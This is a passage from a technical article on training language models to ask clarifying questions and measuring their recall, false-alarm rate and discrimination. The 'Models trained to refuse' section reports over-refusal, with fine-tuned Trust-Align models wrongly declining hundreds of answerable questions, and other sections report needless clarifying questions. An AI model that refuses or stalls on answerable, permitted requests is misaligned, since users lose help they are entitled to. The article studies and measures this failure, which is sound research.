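
This also complicates comparisons with methods that use a fixed penalty for asking. On the financial tables, Berant and colleagues' model asked clarifying questions on 42.9% of ambiguous queries, averaged over all three penalties, compared with 81.3% for CIGAsk on the same base model. One of those three penalties is so high that many questions aren't worth asking. Even choosing the best action in hindsight led to questions on only 43.5% of ambiguous queries.

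A developer can change the model's threshold for asking without retraining by stating the penalty for a question in the prompt, but the share of underspecified tasks in training still affects that threshold. Suppose the user's reply raises accuracy by G points when a detail is missing and by nothing otherwise. If p is the probability that a detail is missing, the model should ask when p × G exceeds the penalty. A model trained on an even mixture but used where 10% of tasks lack a detail estimates p at 69% when it is really 20%. To make it start asking at a true probability of 20%, the developer should state a penalty of 0.69G instead of 0.2G, about 3.5 times the true value.

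### Measuring the value of each question

CLEAT, the method of Huang and colleagues, compares attempts that ask a question with attempts that continue from the same point without asking. If the attempts that ask score 0.8 on average and the others 0.6, the question is worth 0.2. A small separate model, the controller, learns to predict these values. After training, the agent asks the question with the highest predicted value if that value is above zero. The threshold is zero because the scores already include any penalty for asking.

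This approach separates useful questions from those that only reveal something about the user. If the only two available flights are with the same airline, asking which airline the traveller prefers is informative but can't change the booking, whereas asking for the latest acceptable arrival time might. CIGAsk's information gain also excludes irrelevant facts, because it measures only the effect on the right answer. But it uses a frozen model to estimate that effect, while CLEAT measures what the current agent achieves with the reply.

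The paired attempts also avoid the problem of groups in which every attempt makes the same choice. CLEAT always includes some attempts that ask, and compares each with the average of those that continued freely. The agent can still ask later in the attempts that continued freely, so a difference near zero may mean that the question is useless or that the agent would have asked it anyway.

Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and averaged the results over three runs. On IN3, a benchmark that includes both underspecified and fully specified instructions, the agent was right about whether to ask in 84.0% of cases, compared with 77.5% for supervised fine-tuning and 66.1% for GRPO. On a travel-planning test, CLEAT scored 63.7% and GRPO 42.3%. The trained agent scored 59.5% on travel planning without the controller, so most of the improvement over GRPO did not depend on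 the controller.

The training share also matters, even without labels. The value of a question is an average over the hidden goals that fit the request, and the training data determines how common each goal is. If most training users who ask for a flight to Vienna leave out a date that isn't in their calendar, the controller will learn that asking for the date is valuable. Unless it can see the calendar, it will then overestimate the value of asking users whose calendars contain the date.

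CLEAT also needs to restart an episode many times from the same point with the same hidden goal, which is easy with a simulated user but impractical with real people. A fixed procedure proposes the details to ask about, so the controller can't choose a detail that the procedure misses.

### Rewarding precision and recall together

Each task in HiL-Bench is missing several details, and the agent has to find these gaps as it works. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues score agents with Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of questions that target a real gap) and recall (the share of gaps that the agent asks about). An agent that finds four of five gaps with 50 questions has a precision of 8% and a recall of 80%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

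Ask-F1 is hard to use directly as a reward because it gives one number at the end of a long episode, so training used simpler rewards and penalties instead. The agent earned 0.3 for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. At the end of the episode, it also earned a reward equal to the fraction of gaps it had found.

Based on the rewards for individual questions alone, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25% chance of targeting a new gap. In a task with four gaps, finding one also adds 0.25 to the final reward, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. The training therefore encourages the model to ask even when a question is much more likely to be irrelevant than useful. That suits tasks where every gap prevents success. The trained 32-billion-parameter model improved on both precision and recall.

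The training set contained no fully specified tasks, however, and Ask-F1 can't score them properly because recall is undefined when there are no gaps. An agent that correctly asks nothing gets no credit. To add such tasks, a developer would need a separate scoring rule, such as the same final reward of 1 for finishing correctly, minus a penalty for each question. If the penalty stayed at 0.1, a needless question would barely lower the reward. A developer who raised it would have to take into account how many fully specified tasks the mixture contains.

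## Testing whether the model learned when not to ask

Even with a sensible mixture and a matching reward, training can produce a model that asks about the wrong tasks. If most of the test tasks are underspecified, a model that has only learned to ask more often can look much improved. To find out what training achieved, a developer needs to test the model on several kinds of task and count each type of error separately.

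### Building the test set

The test needs four groups of tasks that the model hasn't trained on.

| Group | Right behaviour | What failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | Ask about the incomplete version only | The model overlooks the detail, or its threshold is wrong |
| Easy clear tasks | Proceed | The model asks too readily in general |
| Hard clear tasks | Find the detail in the context and proceed | The model reacts to vague wording |
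| Graded tasks | Ask more often as guessing does more harm | The threshold is in the wrong place, or the model treats all gaps alike |

The test should record whether the model asks, not whether it calls a request ambiguous, since Su and Cardie found a very large gap between the two.

Suppose a model asks about only the incomplete version in 60 of 100 matched pairs, about both versions in 15, about neither in 20, and about only the complete version in 5. Its ask recall is 75% and its false-alarm rate is 20%. The 55-point difference comes only from the 60 correct pairs and the 5 reversed ones. A model that ignored the missing detail would produce about as many reversed pairs as correct ones. An exact McNemar test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven by chance alone.

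A model's probabilities show more about what it has learned than its choices do. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 models on when to use a tool, for example whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A model that answers "yes" for both rooms may be ignoring how dry the room is, or it may give "yes" a higher probability for the dry room but be too willing to act. Similarly, a model that asks for the date whether or not a flight request includes it may only need a higher threshold for asking, provided that its probability of asking is higher when the date is missing. If the two probabilities are equal, the model hasn't learned to check for the date.

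On graded tasks, the developer can plot how often the model asks against the expected loss from guessing. The model's threshold is the loss at which it asks half the time, and a steeper curve means it distinguishes more sharply between losses above and below that threshold. Dong and colleagues fitted a similar curve to how often models accepted an action, using scores from −3 to +3 for how much closer a tool would bring the room to normal. Models accepted harmful actions less often, but no model accepted very helpful actions reliably more often than slightly helpful ones. A model trained to ask could likewise ask about a missing seat preference as often as a missing date, and only graded tasks would reveal this.

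Annotators don't always agree on whether a question is ambiguous. In *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026), 8.5% of the development questions had both an "ambiguous" and an "unambiguous" label and were excluded from the evaluation. The paper also checked the simulated user's replies and found that they contained the expected answer for 1.7% of the model's questions.

Evaluators should also run the same test on the untrained model, with and without a prompt that warns of missing information. Qiu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRIL, their method for incomplete mathematics problems. Training raised the model's detection of gaps in grade-school problems from 65.0% to 80.4%, but a prompt alone raised it to 80.8%.

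### Ask precision at the real base rate

Unlike recall and the false-alarm rate, ask precision depends on how many tasks of each kind the test contains. If b is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-alarm rate, precision is

b × R ÷ (b × R + (1 − b) × F).

Qiu and colleagues tested GRIL's 1.5-billion-parameter model on 3,814 problems, half of them incomplete, and measured a recall (R) of 86.1% and a precision of 96.1%. Because complete and incomplete problems were equally common, the false-positive rate (F) is R × (1 − precision) ÷ precision, or 0.861 × 0.039 ÷ 0.961 = 3.5%. If only 10% of problems were incomplete, the same recall and false-positive rate would give the 73% precision mentioned earlier.

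If 16% of 1,000 questions were ambiguous, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that Li and colleagues trained with CIGAsk would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous questions and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so only 39% of its requests would be about ambiguous questions.

| Base rate | GRIL, 1.5B | CIGAsk, Qwen 7B | CIGAsk, Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96% | 77% | 96% |
| 16% | 82% | 39% | 83% |
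| 10% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| 5% | 56% | 15% | 58% |

GRIL and CIGAsk were tested differently, so the table can't be used to rank them. Its figures also depend on both rates staying the same in the product, where the two kinds of task may be harder to tell apart.

At a low base rate, small differences in the false-alarm rate change precision a lot. GRIL's test had about 1,900 complete problems, which puts its precision at a 10% base rate between 69% and 78%. With only 300 complete problems, the range would be 63% to 87%. A test for such a product therefore needs many complete tasks.

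The false-alarm rate also depends on the mix of easy and hard clear tasks. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, Granite-4.0-micro asked needlessly on 1.5% of easy clear queries and 12.7% of hard ones. If 10% of a product's requests were underspecified, the model's precision would be 82% if 5% of all requests were hard but clear, and 64% if 30% were. For the version trained without hard clear examples, the same change would lower precision from 64% to 32%. A developer who labels real requests to estimate the base rate should therefore count the hard clear ones too.

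High precision alone isn't enough. In *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026), which tests how models reuse remembered information, one Qwen set-up had 100% precision for clarifying questions but chose to ask on only one of the 12 items that needed a question.

Reporting overall accuracy along with recall is better, but it still doesn't directly show the false-alarm rate, which is how often the model asks about fully specified instructions. CLEAT, the method of Huang and colleagues, asked for clarification on 85.6% of underspecified instructions and made the right decision on 84.0% of all instructions. Because overall accuracy averages over both kinds of instruction, the model must have been right on fewer than 84% of the fully specified ones, which implies a false-alarm rate above 16%.

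### A moved threshold or better discrimination

The developer can see what the training share changed by training the same model on several shares, keeping everything else fixed, and plotting each version's recall against its false-alarm rate. As in the booking example, versions on the same rising curve differ only in their threshold for asking, and a version above that curve is better at telling underspecified tasks from fully specified ones.

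None of the comparisons of training shares above reports both rates for a model that asks questions, but variants of CIGAsk illustrate how to read such a plot. The last column below estimates the recall the standard version would have if only its threshold were changed to match each variant's false-alarm rate. The estimate again assumes equal bell curves.

| Version of CIGAsk | False-alarm rate | Actual recall | Recall from a threshold change alone |
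|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.0% | 87.3% | – |
| 7-billion-parameter simulated user | 22.0% | 85.6% | 84% |
| Larger bonus (ρ = 0.5) | 18.8% | 78.9% | 82% |
| Replies scored by the model in training | 9.8% | 23.3% | 69% |

The second and third versions lie close to the standard version's curve, within the margin of error for about 300 ambiguous questions. The last version lies far below it. In that run, Li and colleagues scored the value of each reply with the model they were training instead of a frozen model. The trained model became much worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, so its low false-alarm rate doesn't show that it was more careful.

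These estimates come from signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (discrimination) from the criterion (the threshold):

d′ = z(R) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(R) + z(F))

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a positive c means a bias toward not asking.

GRIL raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's d′ from 1.8 to 2.9 and lowered its c from 1.1 to 0.4, so training improved discrimination and made the model more likely to ask. A lower threshold alone would have raised recall from 42% to about 50%, but recall actually reached 86%.

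Small tests can't reliably detect small differences in d′. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model assesses damaged buildings, treats a change in d′ of up to 0.10 as no change in discrimination. But with 300 tasks of each kind, a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 20%, d′ has a margin of error of about 0.23.

A model's accuracy can rise without any improvement in discrimination, its ability to tell cases apart. As *FearCaut-Qwen* points out, if a benchmark contains many dangerous buildings, a model scores higher just by calling more buildings dangerous. Dong and colleagues produced such gains deliberately. They shifted the internal activity of four models towards answering yes, then trained each original model to imitate its shifted copy. All four became more likely to act on every other benchmark scored. On the five benchmarks where the researchers could measure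 discrimination without a fixed threshold, it changed by no more than 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Accuracy averaged over the two kinds of task still rose by up to six points where a model had started out reluctant to act, though in the worst case it fell by about ten.

The threshold-free measure is the area under the curve of recall against false alarms. It equals the probability that the model is more likely to ask about a random incomplete task than about a random complete one. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that a model's confidence levels act as several thresholds, so one model can supply several points on the curve. The developer can record the probability of asking for every test task, then count the model as asking when that probability is above 10%, above 20% and so on. This avoids assuming equal bell curves, but it requires access to the model's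 probabilities.

### Models trained to refuse

Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DECLINECRAFT*, show what a one-sided test can miss. They asked 27 models 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The models could use their own knowledge and passages from a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, which contained the answers to 700 of the questions. The other 300 were about features added to the game later, such as how much protection copper horse armour gives, and a model should have said that it didn't know.

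They also tested three models that other researchers had fine-tuned to refuse, along with the models from which these started.

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions attempted | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.7% | not stated | 49.1% |
| Trust-Align 3B | 89.3% | 43.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.0% | not stated | 57.9% |
| Trust-Align 7B | 89.7% | 42.7% | 24.5% |
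| Qwen2.5-3B with Abstain-R1's prompt | 75.7% | 75.9% | not stated |
| Abstain-R1 3B | 87.7% | 73.1% | 44.9% |

The smaller Trust-Align model declined about 268 questions correctly and 395 wrongly, so 60% of its refusals were mistakes. Testing only on unanswerable questions would miss these mistakes, and both Trust-Align models look excellent on those questions. The smaller model hadn't lost much knowledge, since it was about as accurate as the original model on the questions it attempted (52.2% against 50.3%). The original model had scored 43.2% on the 395 questions that the smaller one wrongly declined.

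Trust-Align learned to refuse whenever the retrieved documents lack the answer, whereas DeclineCraft also accepts answers from memory. This mismatch probably explains only a small part of the refusals, since the retrieved passages included the relevant one for 91% of the answerable questions.

Thakur and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moved the three models along the existing trade-off rather than beyond it. Their trade-off curve joins the best results of other, mostly larger models, so it doesn't show whether a fine-tuned model discriminates better than it did before fine-tuning. Abstain-R1's published rates allow that comparison. Its prompt alone raised the original model's refusals of unanswerable questions from 35.7% to 75.7%, most of the total gain. Under the bell-curve assumption, lowering the threshold without improving discrimination would then have raised the rate to about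 78%, but training raised it to 87.7%. Training probably improved discrimination a little, although larger models still did better.

### Transfer and side effects

Testing a model on unfamiliar tasks can show whether it has learned to ask too often outside its training data. After training on financial tables, CIGAsk's 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked for clarification on 5.6% of 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 9.4% of 500 search queries from NQ Open. Both rates are far below its 26.0% false-alarm rate on the tables, so it hadn't learned to ask about everything.

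Neither sample had labels for ambiguity, so these figures can't show whether the model asked about the right questions. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* reports that 47–59% of questions are ambiguous in what appears to be AmbigQA, which draws on the same queries as NQ Open. At those rates, the model's recall on NQ Open was at most about 20%.

The example questions vary in quality. "Which year are you asking about?" makes sense for a query about who won an Oscar "this month". But for a question about a gangster in Alcatraz, the model asked whether the user meant the gangster due for release in November 1939, which looks more like a restatement than a request for a missing detail.

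When Li and colleagues required the trained model to answer directly, it scored slightly higher than the original model on both TriviaQA (56.2 versus 54.0) and NQ Open (25.9 versus 25.1), so training had not damaged its ability to answer. This test couldn't measure any harm from needless questions, because the model wasn't allowed to ask any.

GRIL also improved accuracy on complete problems.

| Model | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after | MATH500, before | MATH500, after |
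|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.0% | 69.7% | 26.4% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.1% | 83.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% |

Qiu and colleagues suggest that learning to check for missing information makes a model reason more carefully. The gain could equally come from practice at solving problems, since half of the training problems were complete and the model was rewarded for solving them correctly. Comparing it with a model trained for equally long on complete problems alone would help separate these explanations.

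Both models also detected more gaps in general-knowledge and common-sense questions. All of those questions were incomplete, so the test can't show whether false alarms also rose. Qiu and colleagues created the gaps with the same deletion procedure they used in training, so the result doesn't show whether the models would notice what real users leave out.

Discrimination may transfer less well than a change of threshold. When Dong and colleagues trained their models on correct answers, accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points. On other benchmarks, discrimination rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers had effects of similar size. A test set that resembles the training data can't rule out such a failure to transfer.

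Real requests that users left incomplete are the best check on synthetic ones. A developer who has too few of them can at least train a classifier to check whether wording alone reveals which synthetic requests are incomplete. Thakur and colleagues removed the names of game items from their questions and trained a simple classifier to predict which were unanswerable. Its AUC was 0.57, close to chance. They also found that models refused correctly more often when the questions lacked their opening scenario (57.4% versus 50.9%). Tests that use short requests without context may therefore overstate how well a model notices missing information in longer ones.

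### From symptom to remedy

If the model distinguishes well between tasks that need a question and tasks that don't, but asks too often or too rarely, the training data may not need to change. On five benchmarks, Dong and colleagues adjusted how readily each of five models acted, using 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of the adjustment. Accuracy fell in one of the 25 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 12 when they pushed every model towards acting.

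Reading the model's needless questions helps identify faults in the training data. On complete data-science tasks, *Ambig-DS* found that most needless questions concerned style preferences, information already in the prompt or data, or matters outside the task. Questions about facts stated in the prompt suggest a different fault than questions about details hidden in a file.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change in the data | Experimental support |
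|---|---|---|---|
| Asks everywhere, even on easy clear tasks | Too few complete tasks, or too small a penalty for needless questions | Add complete tasks | Partial. In Song and colleagues' refusal experiments, two models were about 10 points less accurate at a 50% share than at 0%. For questions, the argument rests on calculation. |
| Never asks | Too few underspecified tasks, or a starting model that never asks | Raise the underspecified share and include examples of good questions | Partial. Raising the share from 1% to 10% taught three of Song and colleagues' four models to refuse. Li and colleagues raised ask recall from 17% to 87% by changing the reward, not the data. |
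| Asks about stated facts | All training requests lacked a detail | Add the complete version of each request as a separate task | Indirect. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' model had this fault after training on incomplete issues, but they corrected it with reinforcement learning. |
| Fails only on hard clear tasks | All complete training tasks looked complete | Add hard clear tasks | Direct, but from one model. In *A Small Model Asks Better*, accuracy on these tasks was 87% with such examples and 35% without them. |
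| Does well only on synthetic deletions | Traces of editing, or only one kind of gap | Edit both versions, vary the gaps and add real incomplete requests | None of the studies above tests this remedy for asking questions. |
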